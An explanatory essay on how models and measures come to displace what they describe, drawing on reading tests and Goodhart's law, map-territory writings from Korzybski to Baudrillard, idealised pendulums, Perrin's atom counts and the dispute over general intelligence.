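# When models and measures displace the reality they describe

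## What does it mean to treat a model as more real than the thing it describes?

A model is a simplified stand-in that people use to describe something, predict it or make decisions about it. Maps, equations, economic forecasts, exam scores and credit ratings are all models. Each leaves out most of what it stands for. Philosophers, statisticians and social scientists have long warned that people forget this and come to trust a map over the ground it shows, or to pursue a number instead of the goal it was meant to serve. The warning covers several different errors, and evidence that people make one is often not evidence that they make another.

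People treat a model as more real than the thing it describes when they habitually rely on the model even though the two disagree, or when nobody has looked at the thing. Hardly anyone who does this thinks that a forecast literally exists more solidly than the weather. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) grants that modelling has contributed greatly to understanding and forecasting in many fields, but it criticises acting in the real world on answers that are "optimal" only inside an imperfect simulation. It favours giving decision-makers estimates of real-world quantities, with the uncertainty clearly stated.

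### The terms, and a school district

Suppose a school district wants its children to read well. It cannot watch thousands of children read, so it gives them a reading test every spring and judges its schools by the results.

| Term | Meaning | In the district |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A simplified stand-in that people use to describe, predict or decide about something | Any summary of how well the children read, including the scores |
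| Measure | A number that a fixed procedure yields and that its users take to reflect some property | A child's score on the test |
| Construct | The property that the measure should reflect | Reading ability |
| Goal | What the decision-maker wants in the end | Children who read well |
| Proxy | A measure that people use in decisions in place of the goal, because the goal is hard to observe | The scores, once the district judges schools by them |
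| Target | A value of a measure that someone in authority tells or pays others to reach | "90 percent of third-graders must pass" |

One number can fill several of these rows. The score is a measure as soon as an examiner adds it up, and it becomes a proxy when the district praises or closes a school based on it. The construct and the goal are also easy to confuse. A test could measure reading ability perfectly and still be a poor proxy for a district's goal if the district also hopes children will keep reading after they leave school. Philosophers of science use "target" differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, a model's "target system" is the selected part of the world that it represents, such as the gas that a billiard-ball model describes. Here, a target is always a number to reach.

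In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth lists test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health, and GDP for welfare. He notes that a proxy may count only some of the features that matter, combine the right features too crudely, or track something that merely correlates with what people care about. A reading test falls short mainly by leaving out features that matter.

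### Why nobody can do without stand-ins

The American Federation of Teachers' *Rethinking Reading* describes comprehension as a complex ability that draws on background knowledge, reasoning, vocabulary and grammar. It varies with the text and the reader's purpose, and people acquire it over a lifetime. Nobody can inspect this ability directly, so people reason about it through something simpler, as a doctor learns about a patient's bones from an X-ray. The encyclopedia entry *Scientific Representation* calls this "surrogative reasoning", a term it takes from the philosopher Swoyer.

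Education Week (2008) relayed an example from Daniel Koretz, who teaches educational measurement at Harvard. A typical high-school student knows about 11,000 root words, and a vocabulary test has room for perhaps 40. Suppose the examiner draws those 40 at random from a list of 20,000. The student should get about 22 right (40 × 11,000 ÷ 20,000), and luck will usually shift the result by about three in either direction. Each word on the test represents 500 on the list, so a test lasting a few minutes can estimate the student's vocabulary to within roughly 1,600 words. The 40 words matter only as a sample. Koretz compared this to a political poll when he spoke to the blogger Eduwonkette (2008), in *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?* A small sample from a large domain causes no great trouble as long as little depends on the result.

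Without the test, the district would still rely on stand-ins. A teacher who listens to a child read aloud for ten minutes also judges from a sample, and other teachers will find that judgement hard to compare with their own.

The district can still go wrong in at least four ways. People can mistakenly believe that the score is reading ability. They can make the score their aim. The statistical relation between the score and reading can fail once someone rewards the score. Finally, lessons and the idea of reading itself can change to fit the test. This classification is the report's own, and the writers cited for each sense do not use it.

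### Taking the score for the ability

Researchers and clinicians can also mistake a test for the ability it measures, even though they have no school ranking to protect. In *Reading Comprehension Tests Vary in the Skills They Assess*, Keenan, Betjemann and Olson (2008) observed that people often use comprehension tests interchangeably, as if they all measured the same thing. They gave five popular tests to 510 Colorado children aged 8 to 18. The correlations between the tests ranged from .31 to .70, where 1 means perfect agreement. Even two assessments of the same passage, one by retelling and one by questions, correlated at only .41.

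The two tests that agreed best, at .70, did so largely because both depended on decoding, the skill of turning print into words. In one, the child picks the picture that matches a sentence, and in the other, the child supplies a missing word. The ability to understand spoken language, apart from decoding, accounted for only 5 and 7 percent of the variation in their scores. A child who follows a story well but struggles to sound out words will score poorly on these two tests and may do better on others.

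The choice of test can affect whether a child is diagnosed with a comprehension deficit. In an earlier study that Keenan and colleagues cite, 43.5 percent of the children had a deficit according to at least one of three tests, and 9.4 percent had one according to all three.

The underlying mistake, which psychologists call the jingle fallacy, is to assume that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name. In *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading*, Lee, Godwin and colleagues (2024) report that two tests of "reading comprehension" correlated at 0.21 and 0.15 in two samples of adults from their earlier work. Those figures probably exaggerate the mismatch, because one test had low reliability and nearly all the participants read well, which also lowers correlations. They also cite experiments in which college students who hadn't read the passages answered 44 to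 47 percent of the questions on the other test correctly, when guessing would have given 20 percent. General knowledge therefore accounts for part of a score, although Lee and colleagues say the test clearly measures more than that. Reading Rockets' *What Do Reading Comprehension Tests Measure?* describes the same effect in a classroom, where two pupils learn their lessons equally well but get very different scores because one knows more about the world.

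Nobody in these cases has gamed a measure, and few researchers would say, if asked, that a score *is* reading ability. Keenan and colleagues infer the assumption from practice, where a clinician has time to give only one test and a label follows from it. The technical name for this is surrogation, which means losing sight of the construct and acting as though the measure were the construct. In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008) attributes much of the misuse of test scores to a failure to grasp that a test only samples something larger, and he thinks this failure has often misled policymakers.

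### Working for the score

In *Unintended Consequences*, the journalist Linda Perlstein (2010) followed the third grade at Tyler Heights, an elementary school in a poor part of Annapolis, Maryland, in the 2000s. The share of third-graders who passed the state reading test rose from 35 to 90 percent in two years. The test asked for paragraph-length answers, so the children practised writing them to a formula, with extra attention to words from the state's content standards. They wrote three poems, and by their teacher's estimate they wrote the paragraph beginning "I know this is a poem because" about 50 times. The science kits stayed mostly shut until after the test.

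The staff did not mistake the test score for the ability to read. Perlstein writes that the teachers knew the drill was a problem but were unwilling or unable to depart from it. On the last day of testing, the principal, Tina McKnight, said that the exam covered "just the bottom of what kids should know". A colleague who had helped to raise the scores admitted that she could not say whether the children were any smarter. Newspapers nevertheless praised the school, and Perlstein writes that phrases like "improving student learning" had by then become synonyms for raising test scores. The public can therefore mistake scores for learning while teachers who know better work to raise them.

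The same split appears in recent reporting. In *Are Books Really Disappearing From American Classrooms?* (Schwartz, 2025), Janeth Cornejo, a literacy coach in Texas, says, "I hate teaching to the test". Her district's middle schools still plan to drop *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, partly because many pupils cannot manage Shakespeare and partly because shorter informational texts are closer to what is on the state test.

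Working for a score need not hurt reading, though. Schwartz reports a University of Sussex study in which researchers asked 20 English teachers to read two whole novels with their classes in 12 weeks. The pupils' scores on a standardised comprehension test rose by the equivalent of 8.5 months of ordinary teaching, or 16 months for the weaker readers. The study had no control group, so the size of the gain is uncertain. If it is even roughly right, even a school concerned only with scores would have a reason to assign whole novels, despite the usual argument for short passages, which is that pupils should practise on texts of the length they will meet in the exam.

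### When the score stops tracking reading

If someone then drills the student on the 40 words of the vocabulary test, the score rises from 22 to 40. The student now knows 11,018 of the 20,000 words on the list, but the earlier reasoning would imply all 20,000. The test words and the marking are the same, but the inference from sample to list has failed because it held only as long as the student was no more likely to know the sampled words than the others.

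This is a small instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Lee and colleagues found a different problem, in which two tests agreed poorly from the start and no reward was involved.

Koretz calls the result score inflation, and in the interview with Eduwonkette he attributed it to high stakes and predictable tests. High stakes give teachers a reason to favour material the test samples over material it omits, but they can drill for the test only if they can guess its content and format. Koretz does not think matching the test more closely to the official curriculum would solve the problem, because even a well-matched test omits most of the curriculum, and a close match can make next year's questions easier to predict. The American Federation of Teachers has published a similar account, in which teaching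 time shifts toward the content the test covers and the formats it uses, such as short passages and closed questions.

Phelps (2017), in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, calls it a popular fallacy that high stakes induce teaching to the test and that such teaching then inflates scores. Tyler Heights cannot settle the dispute, because its pupils drilled but also had at least two and a half hours of reading instruction a day. Some of the rise from 35 to 90 percent may well be real. In a passage printed beside Perlstein's article, Koretz allows that one could live with some distortion if the children were learning more, but he objects that people usually cannot tell the real gains from the bogus ones.

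### Lessons in the shape of the test

Measures can change reading itself, as well as lead people to misjudge or neglect it. Andrew Newman and Jonna Perrillo, in an essay for Post45 (2026), argue that American states and school districts have pressed English teachers to replace whole novels with excerpts because the tests use short passages. About 1,250 teachers answered their survey. When asked for the three strongest influences on their choice of texts, 761 named state standards, 625 named district guidelines, and 95 named parents. A Mississippi teacher wrote that most of the twelfth-graders in their classes had not read an entire novel since elementary school.

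Newman and Perrillo think a change in the definition of reading underlies the use of excerpts. A course made of excerpts makes sense if reading is an analytical skill that can be applied to any few paragraphs, and a pupil who has read only excerpts in class has little reason to think reading is anything more. In *Atomized English* (2026), they and Jeremiah Piña make the related point that classes under test pressure were more likely to offer isolated skill exercises, and that pupils in such classes receive a different message about what reading is for.

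If "reading" comes to mean analyzing short passages, a test made of short passages measures it rather well. The score matches the construct again because the construct has narrowed. Sociologists and philosophers use the term "performativity" for cases like this, in which using a model changes the world so that it fits the model better or worse.

The evidence that this has happened to reading is weaker than the complaints suggest. Newman and Perrillo advocate for literature teaching, and their respondents chose to take part. Those respondents reported that the whole class read an average of 2.5 whole books, which Newman and Perrillo thought was too high to be typical. Woo (2026), in *Reading Full Books in Secondary English Language Arts Classrooms*, found an average of four full books in a nationally representative survey for the RAND Corporation, with 9 percent of teachers assigning none.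 The two surveys counted slightly different things, but Woo's figure does not support the view that 2.5 is too high. Her data cover a single year and do not isolate testing as a cause.

Excerpts also predate the present tests. Schwartz traces school anthologies of them to the mid-nineteenth century. Chalkbeat's *Most middle and high school teachers still assign full books* (2026) points out that no definitive evidence shows English lessons should center on whole novels. Part of what Newman and Perrillo count as loss therefore reflects a disagreement about the goal of English lessons.

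### Does anyone have to be confused?

One of their respondents teaches in a Washington state district that bought a curriculum under which a pupil might finish four years of high school without reading a complete book. This teacher didn't mistake excerpts for reading or want to teach to them, and chose to add two books to the tenth-grade course. In every other class that followed the curriculum as written, the lessons had changed whatever the teachers believed. At Tyler Heights, too, recognizing the difference between the measure and the learning changed very little. A clinician who diagnoses a child from a single test does mistake the measure for the condition, and may harm the child even when no target is involved.

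Neth studies a mathematical model in which belief plays no part. Resources are limited, every good feature of the world requires some of them, and a process maximizes a proxy. Under these assumptions, the features that the proxy omits end up at their lowest possible level, because any resources used on them could have raised the proxy instead. Neth shows that people are sometimes still no worse off than when they started.

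A good deal of practical advice depends on how much of the harm comes from confusion. If the damage comes from people who mistake the score for reading itself, then reminding them that a test is only a sample should help, but McKnight already knew that.

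## Where does the warning against confusing map and territory come from?

The warning is usually worded as "the map is not the territory". Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American engineer who became a theorist of language, introduced that wording in a paper he gave in New Orleans in 1931. By then the philosophers William James and Alfred North Whitehead had each described the error without mentioning maps. The stories of country-sized maps that people now use to illustrate the warning have a separate origin, and in the two best known, by Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges, nobody mistakes the map for the country.

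### Carroll's mile to the mile

Carroll taught mathematics at Oxford under his real name, Charles Dodgson. In his last novel, *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893), the narrator tells Mein Herr, an old traveller from an unnamed country, that the largest really useful map would have a scale of about six inches to the mile (1:10,560). Mein Herr's countrymen had gone on to six yards to the mile (about 1:293), then a hundred yards (about 1:18), and finally a mile to the mile. They have never unrolled that last map because the farmers complained that it would block the sunlight. They now use the country as its own map, which Mein Herr says does "nearly as well".

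Carroll's joke is about the usefulness of maps. A pocket map helps a traveller because it is small and leaves nearly everything out, whereas a traveller would have to walk the whole distance to read a full-scale one. Peters (2008), in *Resemblance made absolutely exact*, enjoys the sly humour of "nearly", which makes the country a slightly inferior substitute for its map. People now use Carroll's map to illustrate the confusion of map and territory, but the joke comes no closer to that error than this one word.

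Carroll comes much closer a few pages later, when he writes about examinations. Mein Herr remembers a time when the examination was "all in all" at his university, and the teachers' main aim was for candidates to know nothing beyond what it required. One pupil nearly managed this, and the few facts he had known but been unable to use were "absolutely trivial". The university then tried paying students a coin for each good answer, and they stopped learning any fact without a fee. Carroll's students were working for the score, as at Tyler Heights more than a century later. He draws no connection between the examinations and the map.

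### Royce's map of England in England

Six years later the Harvard philosopher Josiah Royce invented another impossible map, though he didn't mean it as a warning. Royce (1899), in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, supposes that someone levels a patch of English ground and draws on it a map of England that is exact down to the smallest marking. The map is now part of England's surface, so to be exact it has to include a picture of itself, which has to include a smaller one, and so on without end. Royce says that an observer with perfect eyesight who found a last map in the series would know that the mapmaker had failed to make an exact map.

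A one-dimensional version shows how the nesting works. Suppose a straight road 500 kilometres long has a 1:100 map of itself on a five-kilometre strip of its surface, starting 99 kilometres from the southern end. A place *x* kilometres from that end appears on the map at kilometre 99 + *x*/100. The map runs from kilometre 99 to kilometre 104, so its image of itself runs from 99.99 to 100.04, and the next image from 99.9999 to 100.0004. The images shrink towards kilometre 100, the only place that lies exactly on its own image, since 99 + 100/100 = 100. Royce noted that his maps would cluster around such a point. Peters compares it to the "You are here" dot on a street map, which people need only when the map stands inside the area it shows.

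Royce used the map to answer the English philosopher F. H. Bradley, who thought that any idea leading to an endless series contradicted itself and so could describe only appearance. Royce replied with a definition of infinity from the mathematician Richard Dedekind. A collection is infinite if its members can be paired one to one with the members of only a part of it, as the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on can be paired with the even numbers 2, 4, 6 and so on. This defines infinity without referring to an endless series. In the same way, the endless maps all follow from one short, clear instruction, even though nobody could carry it out.

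Royce went on to claim that the universe contains a complete image of itself, which is nearly the opposite of a warning about maps. Elsewhere in the same work, he was more cautious about how closely an idea should resemble its object. Peters quotes him as saying that a ledger records a shop's transactions better than any number of phonographs and film cameras could, and that an idea would be false if it "did look too much like its object".

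### James on "nothing but"

James (1909), Royce's friend and debating partner, gives the warning itself in *The Meaning of Truth*. He begins by defending abstraction. By picking out one feature of a situation, a concept reminds us of other things that share it and lets us expect the same consequences. People without concepts would be "like men hopping on one foot". But for James, a concept has served its purpose only when we return to the particular case knowing more about it than before.

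James used the term "vicious abstractionism" for a habit of misusing concepts. Someone picks out one feature of a rich situation, classes the situation under it, and then reasons as if the situation were "nothing but" an instance of that concept, ignoring its other features. James thought this habit caused more than half of the trouble metaphysicians have with their paradoxes.

James's main example is free will. The philosopher Fullerton had argued that if he freely gives a dollar to a blind beggar, neither his tender heart nor the beggar's misery can explain the gift, because a free act has no causes. James answers that ordinary believers in free will mean only that two futures are open at certain moments and that either would grow out of the same past, just as a train keeps its passengers and momentum whichever way the switch sends it. He objects that Fullerton treats the one discontinuity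 in a choice as if it ruled out all the continuity around it.

James was defending his own doctrines here, and the example is less decisive than he makes it sound. A determinist can accept everything about the train and still ask why it went left. If the giver's tender heart was equally compatible with walking past, it does not explain why he stopped. This objection is an inference from the concept of a free choice, and the determinist can make it without forgetting anything about the giver. So to support a charge of vicious abstractionism, the accuser has to show that somebody reasoned from a single feature and also name an omitted feature that would change the conclusion.

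### Whitehead and the location of matter

James accused his opponents of leaving out parts of a situation that they could still see in full. Whitehead, an English mathematician who had moved to Harvard, thought a whole civilisation had inherited an abstraction and forgotten that it was one. In *Science and the Modern World* (1925), he calls mistaking the abstract for the concrete the fallacy of misplaced concreteness. It is a form of what is now usually called reification.

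Whitehead's own example is "simple location". Seventeenth-century physics described the world as bits of matter, each in a definite region of space for a definite stretch of time. A bit of matter has simple location if that description is enough to say where it is, with no essential reference to any other place or time. Whitehead didn't think physicists were wrong to work this way. He says the combined work of Galileo, Descartes, Huygens and Newton has some right to be called humanity's greatest single intellectual success. The mistake was to take these conveniently isolated bits for the basic constituents of nature.

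Whitehead argues that the mistake creates problems that then look insoluble. One is how to justify induction, the practice of inferring the future from the past. If nothing about a piece of matter now refers to any other time, no fact about the present gives a reason to expect anything tomorrow. Such objects, he writes, "can tell us only that they are where they are". Another problem is that the bits of matter have no colour or scent, so philosophers had to move these qualities into the mind, leaving nature soundless and colourless.

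Whitehead suggested instead that the basic elements of nature might be vibrations, and he compared them to a musical note. The A that orchestras tune to vibrates 440 times a second, so a single vibration takes a little over two thousandths of a second. At any instant there is only air at a certain pressure, not a note. If matter resembles the note, matter at an instant is something a physicist has abstracted from a longer process.

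Much of the argument depends on that "if". Whitehead's name for the fallacy is still used, but few philosophers or physicists adopted his metaphysics, and readers who reject his account of matter may deny that simple location is an example of the fallacy. Anyone who calls something an abstraction claims to know what it was abstracted from, and in this case people disagree about that. The reading test is easier to judge because teachers can observe a child's reading in other ways.

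### The rest of Korzybski's sentence

Korzybski introduced the map metaphor. He reprinted his 1931 paper in *Science and Sanity* (1933), the founding book of what he called general semantics, a programme for training people to distinguish words from things. He credited the mathematician Eric Temple Bell with a similar phrase, "the map is not the thing mapped".

Alfred Korzybski wrote that a map is not the territory, but that a correct one has "a similar structure to the territory, which accounts for its usefulness". People usually quote only the first half. By structure he meant relations such as order. A traveller going from west to east reaches Paris, then Dresden, then Warsaw, so a map that puts Paris between Dresden and Warsaw has the wrong structure and will lead travellers astray. The diagram of the London Underground gets most of the distances wrong, but it keeps the order of the stations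 and the places where the lines cross, and passengers who want to change trains need little else.

With its second half restored, the sentence explains why models work as well as why they are not the things they represent. It also becomes harder to use as a rebuttal. "The map is not the territory" is true of every forecast, good or bad, so it is no objection to a particular one. A critic who follows Korzybski has to name a relation that the model gets wrong. Korzybski says less about which relations matter, which depends on the user. For example, a tourist who wants to walk between two Underground stations needs the distances that the diagram distorts.

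Korzybski added that an ideally correct map would include a map of the map, a map of that map, and so on, and he credited Royce with noticing this first. Royce had used the regress to illustrate infinity. Korzybski made it part of the warning by applying it to language, since people can always talk about what they have just said.

### What happens in Borges's story

Borges's one-paragraph story *On Exactitude in Science* describes an empire where cartography becomes so perfect that the map of one province covers a city, and the map of the empire covers a province. When even these maps prove unsatisfactory, the guilds of cartographers make a map the size of the empire that matches it point for point. Later generations, less interested in cartography, see that the map is useless and abandon it to the sun and the winters. Animals and beggars live in its remaining ruins in the western deserts.

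Nobody in the story mistakes the map for the Empire. The people who inherit the map judge it correctly and throw it away. If anyone erred, it was the cartographers, who kept making the map more exact long after this had stopped helping anyone find their way. The story bears on whether a more exact model is a better one, which is a separate question from whether people confuse a model with its subject.

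Borges doesn't simply side with the later generations, though. In Andrew Hurley's translation, they abandoned the map "not without some Pitilessness". An earlier English version, *Of Exactitude in Science*, credited to Borges and Adolfo Bioy Casares, has "not without Irreverence". The Spanish word in *Del Rigor en la Ciencia* (1946), *Impiedad*, allows for both. The last sentence adds that the land contains no other relic of geography. The smaller, presumably usable maps have disappeared along with the absurd one. A reader can reasonably see this as a second mistake, in which people disgusted by one bad model give up the whole discipline.

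In Borges's story, only the map falls to pieces, both in the Spanish and in the two translations. One popular summary wrongly claims that the land and its society decay along with it. The closest support for that claim is that the story opens in an "Imperio" and closes in a "País" (country), which might suggest that the Empire has since fallen. Even if it has, Borges doesn't link its fall to the map.

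Peters points out that critics have also confused this map with Royce's. Royce's map is smaller than England and contains itself, while the cartographers' map is as large as the Empire and covers it. Borges did know Royce's map. He came across it around 1921 in a book by Bertrand Russell, paraphrased it in an essay in 1939, and had turned to Royce's own book by 1944. Peters considers Carroll a closer source. He also cites a historical parallel from the media theorist Bernhard Siegert. From the early sixteenth century the Spanish crown kept a master map of its possessions, the *padrón real*, which officials were supposed to correct constantly from the logs of returning captains. In 1571 the administrator Juan de Ovando called for a complete and certain description of everything in the Indies. A real empire was trying to make its records match its territory one to one, although nothing shows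 that Borges had it in mind.

Borges presented the story as a quotation from a travel book that did not exist, supposedly written in 1658 by Suárez Miranda. The political scientist James C. Scott took the citation at face value. He used the passage as an epigraph in *Seeing Like a State*, his study of how governments simplify what they rule, and credited it to Suárez Miranda. Fernando Coronil (2001) pointed out the mistake in *Smelling Like a Market*, his review of Scott's book. He added that a footnote in Scott's next chapter shows that Scott had heard about a Borges story on maps from a colleague but had not read it. The mistake does not weaken Scott's argument about governments, which rests on episodes such as the planting of German forests.

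### Bateson's maps of maps

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson took up Korzybski's phrase in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972) and asked what the territory is. A mapmaker looks at the land or measures it, then puts the results on paper. The map therefore represents what was on the mapmaker's retina, which was already a representation. Going further back, we find only earlier representations. Bateson concludes that the territory "never gets in at all" and that the mental world is only "maps of maps, ad infinitum".

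Taken literally, Bateson's regress would remove the comparison that Korzybski relied on, because nobody could ever hold a map up against bare land. But Bateson still thought some maps were better than others. In his view, maps record differences in the territory, such as a change in height or vegetation. A chain of causes runs from the hillside to the eye to the paper, and a surveyor can make a mistake at any link. A second surveyor can find the mistake without unfiltered access to the hill, by measuring it another way and seeing whether the results agree. A walker can find it when a path marked on the map leads into a bog. The regress shows that people always check one representation against another, but those checks can still reveal errors.

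### Baudrillard turns the fable round

The French sociologist Jean Baudrillard drew a much more radical conclusion. He opens *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981) with Borges's story and then reverses it. He writes that the map now comes first and produces the territory, which does not outlive it. The shreds of the real world now rot across the map. He calls the result the "hyperreal", a reality generated from models, with no original behind it. In his retelling, the Empire also declines as the map frays, which may be where the claim about the decaying land began.

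Baudrillard supports the reversal by distinguishing pretence from simulation. A man who pretends to be ill stays in bed and lets others believe it, but a man who simulates an illness produces some of its symptoms, so a doctor cannot easily tell whether he is ill. Simulation therefore threatens the difference between true and false, which pretence leaves intact. Baudrillard then describes four stages through which images pass. They first reflect a reality, then distort it, then hide the fact that no reality is there, and finally have no relation to any reality. He thinks that modern media and institutions have reached the last stage, and that even the reversed fable no longer works there because it still assumes that a map and a territory are two different things.

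The main objection is that this leaves no basis for calling anything a simulation. The word needs a contrast with something real, as a flight simulator has with aeroplanes. If nothing is real, calling Los Angeles a simulation tells us nothing about it. Baudrillard's claim that the territory *no longer* precedes the map has the same problem, because it assumes that the territory once did and that he can tell things have changed. He also describes the real as surviving in shreds, which implies that some of it is left to compare with the map.

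A defender can read Baudrillard as exaggerating on purpose, and a more modest version of his claim, that models sometimes come before the things they describe, survives the objection. An architect draws a house before anyone builds it, and the builders then follow the drawing. But the drawing and the house are still different, because the finished house can leak where the drawing shows a sound roof. Much the same is true of Baudrillard's patient, who simulates an illness. He can produce a cough that may well puzzle his doctor, but she can still take an X-ray. The distinction between sick and well would disappear only if he could also simulate the X-ray and every test she thought of after that.

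## If every model leaves things out, when is it a mistake to believe one?

Every model leaves something out, even the ones that work, so an omission alone is no reason to disbelieve one. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *The Role of Models in Science* (1945) that scientists cannot grasp any sizeable part of the universe without replacing it with something simpler. They concluded that models are "a central necessity of scientific procedure", and joked that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one (both reprinted by Today in Science History). Using a cat as its own model would be like using a country as its own map, as the countrymen of Carroll's Mein Herr did. Nothing would be left out, but the cat would be no easier to understand.

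Scientists often repeat the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong, but some are useful. One of his examples was the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. No real gas fits it exactly, but engineers rely on it because the error is usually small. Box's remark gives no way to tell which models are useful, or for what.

### Two ways to go wrong with a pendulum

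Physics students learn that a pendulum *L* metres long takes 2π√(*L*/9.81) seconds to swing over and back. The formula treats the weight as a single point, the string as weightless, the air as absent and the swing as very small. Assumptions like these, which people make knowing they are false, are called idealisations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives frictionless planes and point masses as standard examples.

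For a one-metre pendulum, the formula gives a period of 2.006 seconds. If the pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side, the true period is about 0.2 percent longer. A student with a stopwatch won't notice, but a clockmaker who relied on the formula would sell clocks that lose nearly three minutes a day. At 90 degrees to each side, the true period is 18 percent longer, and even the student would notice the error.

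A student who checks the pendulum formula only at small angles and then applies it at 90 degrees is using a model outside the range where it was known to work. A student can also mistake a feature of the model for a feature of the world. Leaving out the air does no harm when the student is timing a few swings, but with no air and no friction the idealised pendulum never stops, and it would be a mistake to expect a real one to swing forever.

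The same caution applies to physical models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a small wooden car in a wind tunnel has the shape of the real car but not its material. An engineer can use it to learn about air flow, but not about how the real car crumples in a crash.

The philosopher William Wimsatt argued that a false model can help people find a truer one if they know where it is false. An idealised pendulum swings equally wide forever, so the rate at which a real pendulum's swing shrinks measures the friction the model leaves out.

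### Atoms: a fiction that turned out to exist

It is harder to tell which features belong only to the model when nobody can see the thing it describes. Nineteenth-century chemists used atoms to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions, but some eminent scientists, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Ernst Mach, regarded them as a convenient fiction. A critic in 1890 could reasonably have accused anyone who believed in atoms of reification, treating an abstraction as a concrete thing.

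The French physicist Jean Perrin changed most of the doubters' minds with experiments he began publishing in 1908. He was trying to measure Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 18 grams of water. If molecules were only a useful fiction for calculations, there would be no reason to expect unrelated methods of counting them to agree.

One of Perrin's methods used tiny grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, suspended in water. Gravity pulls the grains down while collisions with water molecules scatter them, so they thin out with height, as air does above the ground. If *w* is the weight of a grain minus the water's buoyancy, the number of grains at height *h* is proportional to exp(−*Nwh*/*RT*), where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *N* Avogadro's number. Perrin could measure everything except *N*. In one set of counts,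 at four levels 0.03 millimetres apart, the numbers of grains were in the ratio 100 : 47 : 22.6 : 12. Those grains had an effective weight of about 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons, which makes *N* about 7 × 10²³.

Perrin also measured *N* without using the heights, by tracking how far single grains wandered. Einstein had shown in 1905 that the average squared distance a grain travels in a given direction over a time *t* should be *RTt*/(3π*ηaN*), where *a* is the radius of the grain and *η* the viscosity of the water. This method gave a similar value of *N*. Other physicists had calculated *N* from radioactivity, the charge on the electron and the blue of the sky. In *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin listed more than a dozen values, nearly all between 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern figure is 6.022 × 10²³.

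The agreement is persuasive because the methods could go wrong in different ways. A bad estimate of the grains' weight would spoil the first calculation but not the one based on the colour of the sky. Ostwald conceded that atoms were real, though Mach did not. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen has since argued that Perrin showed only that physicists could determine the quantities in their theory by measurement, not that atoms exist. Several of the methods also share assumptions about how molecules move. But anyone who still calls atoms a fiction has to explain why so many different experiments give the same count.

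Perrin's success did not vindicate everything in the chemists' model. The model treated atoms as indivisible, but physicists had already found electrons inside them. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright similarly holds that electrons exist but that the fundamental laws physicists write for them are false if taken literally. People can have good reason to believe that something exists without believing everything in a model of it.

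### General intelligence: a dispute without a Perrin

In 1904, a few years before Perrin's experiments, the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed another invisible cause. *Bias in mental testing* (Jensen, 1980) describes his finding that scores on all mental tests correlate positively in the general population, so people who do well on vocabulary tend to do well on puzzles too. Spearman inferred that every test draws on one common ability, which he called *g*, and he invented factor analysis to estimate how much of the variation in scores *g* accounts for.

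The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made *g* his main example of reification in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He argued that factor analysis will extract a common factor from any set of quantities that rise and fall together, whether or not they share a cause. His own age, the price of Swiss cheese and the weight of his pet turtle had all gone up over the same ten years, so they correlate strongly, but the factor that summarises them doesn't correspond to anything real.

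Many psychometricians, the specialists in mental measurement, were furious. Jensen (1982), in *The Debunking of Scientific Fossils and Straw Persons*, called the book an example of the ideologically biased science it condemned. Larivee (2011) counted at least 41 reviews, including 14 favourable ones from the popular press and 17 hostile ones, mostly from scientific journals. That split may reflect expertise or wounded pride, and it doesn't settle whether *g* exists. The more substantial reply is that *g* is a hypothesis about why some people do better than others across many tests, and nobody has to picture it as a lump in the brain. Other sciences also propose causes that nobody has seen.

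Gould's charge works against *g* when "the general factor" is only a principal component, a weighted total of the test scores. Borsboom (2006) explains that such a total cannot cause the scores, because it is calculated from them, just as a shopping bill cannot cause the prices on it. Spearman's hypothesis, that ability causes the scores, could be true, so the charge does not work against it.

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) is about what researchers have to believe when they use a latent variable, which is one they cannot observe and infer from several things they can. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. Psychometricians will say that Jane may still be more intelligent, and they can calculate the chance of such a mistake. This makes sense only if the two really differ in some way that the test can get wrong.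 In *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, Peterson reports Hood's objection that a researcher can choose this kind of model without committing to the existence of what it describes. Even if Hood is right, a researcher who uses the model only to summarise data gives up the claim that *g*, or general intelligence, explains anyone's scores.

Borsboom and colleagues warn, however, against believing in *g* because the model fits. They cite a demonstration that people tossing coins can produce "answers" that fit a standard test model perfectly. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised a similar problem for *g* in 1916. Suppose four tests correlate with *g* at .8, .7, .6 and .5. If *g* is all they have in common, the first two should correlate at .8 × .7 = .56. Suppose instead that there is no *g*, only thousands of small, independent abilities, and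 that the tests draw at random on 64, 49, 36 and 25 percent of them. The expected correlation between two tests is then the square root of the product of their shares, and √(.64 × .49) is also .56. The expected correlations for the other pairs are also the same under both accounts, so we can't decide between them by collecting more such data.

Even if *g* explains differences between people, it may not describe anything inside a single person. Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He perceives the numbers, tries out some rules, perhaps remembers Fibonacci, and writes 13. Their account mentions memory and insight but never needs general intelligence. They compare assuming that *g* must exist inside each person to thinking that genes account for 90 percent of one person's height because they account for 90 percent of the variation in height. They also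 cite simulations in which a model with one or two factors fitted the whole group very well, even though most of the simulated people had different mental structures. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger has objected that a real cause must act within individuals. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits him with spelling out how strong these models' assumptions are.

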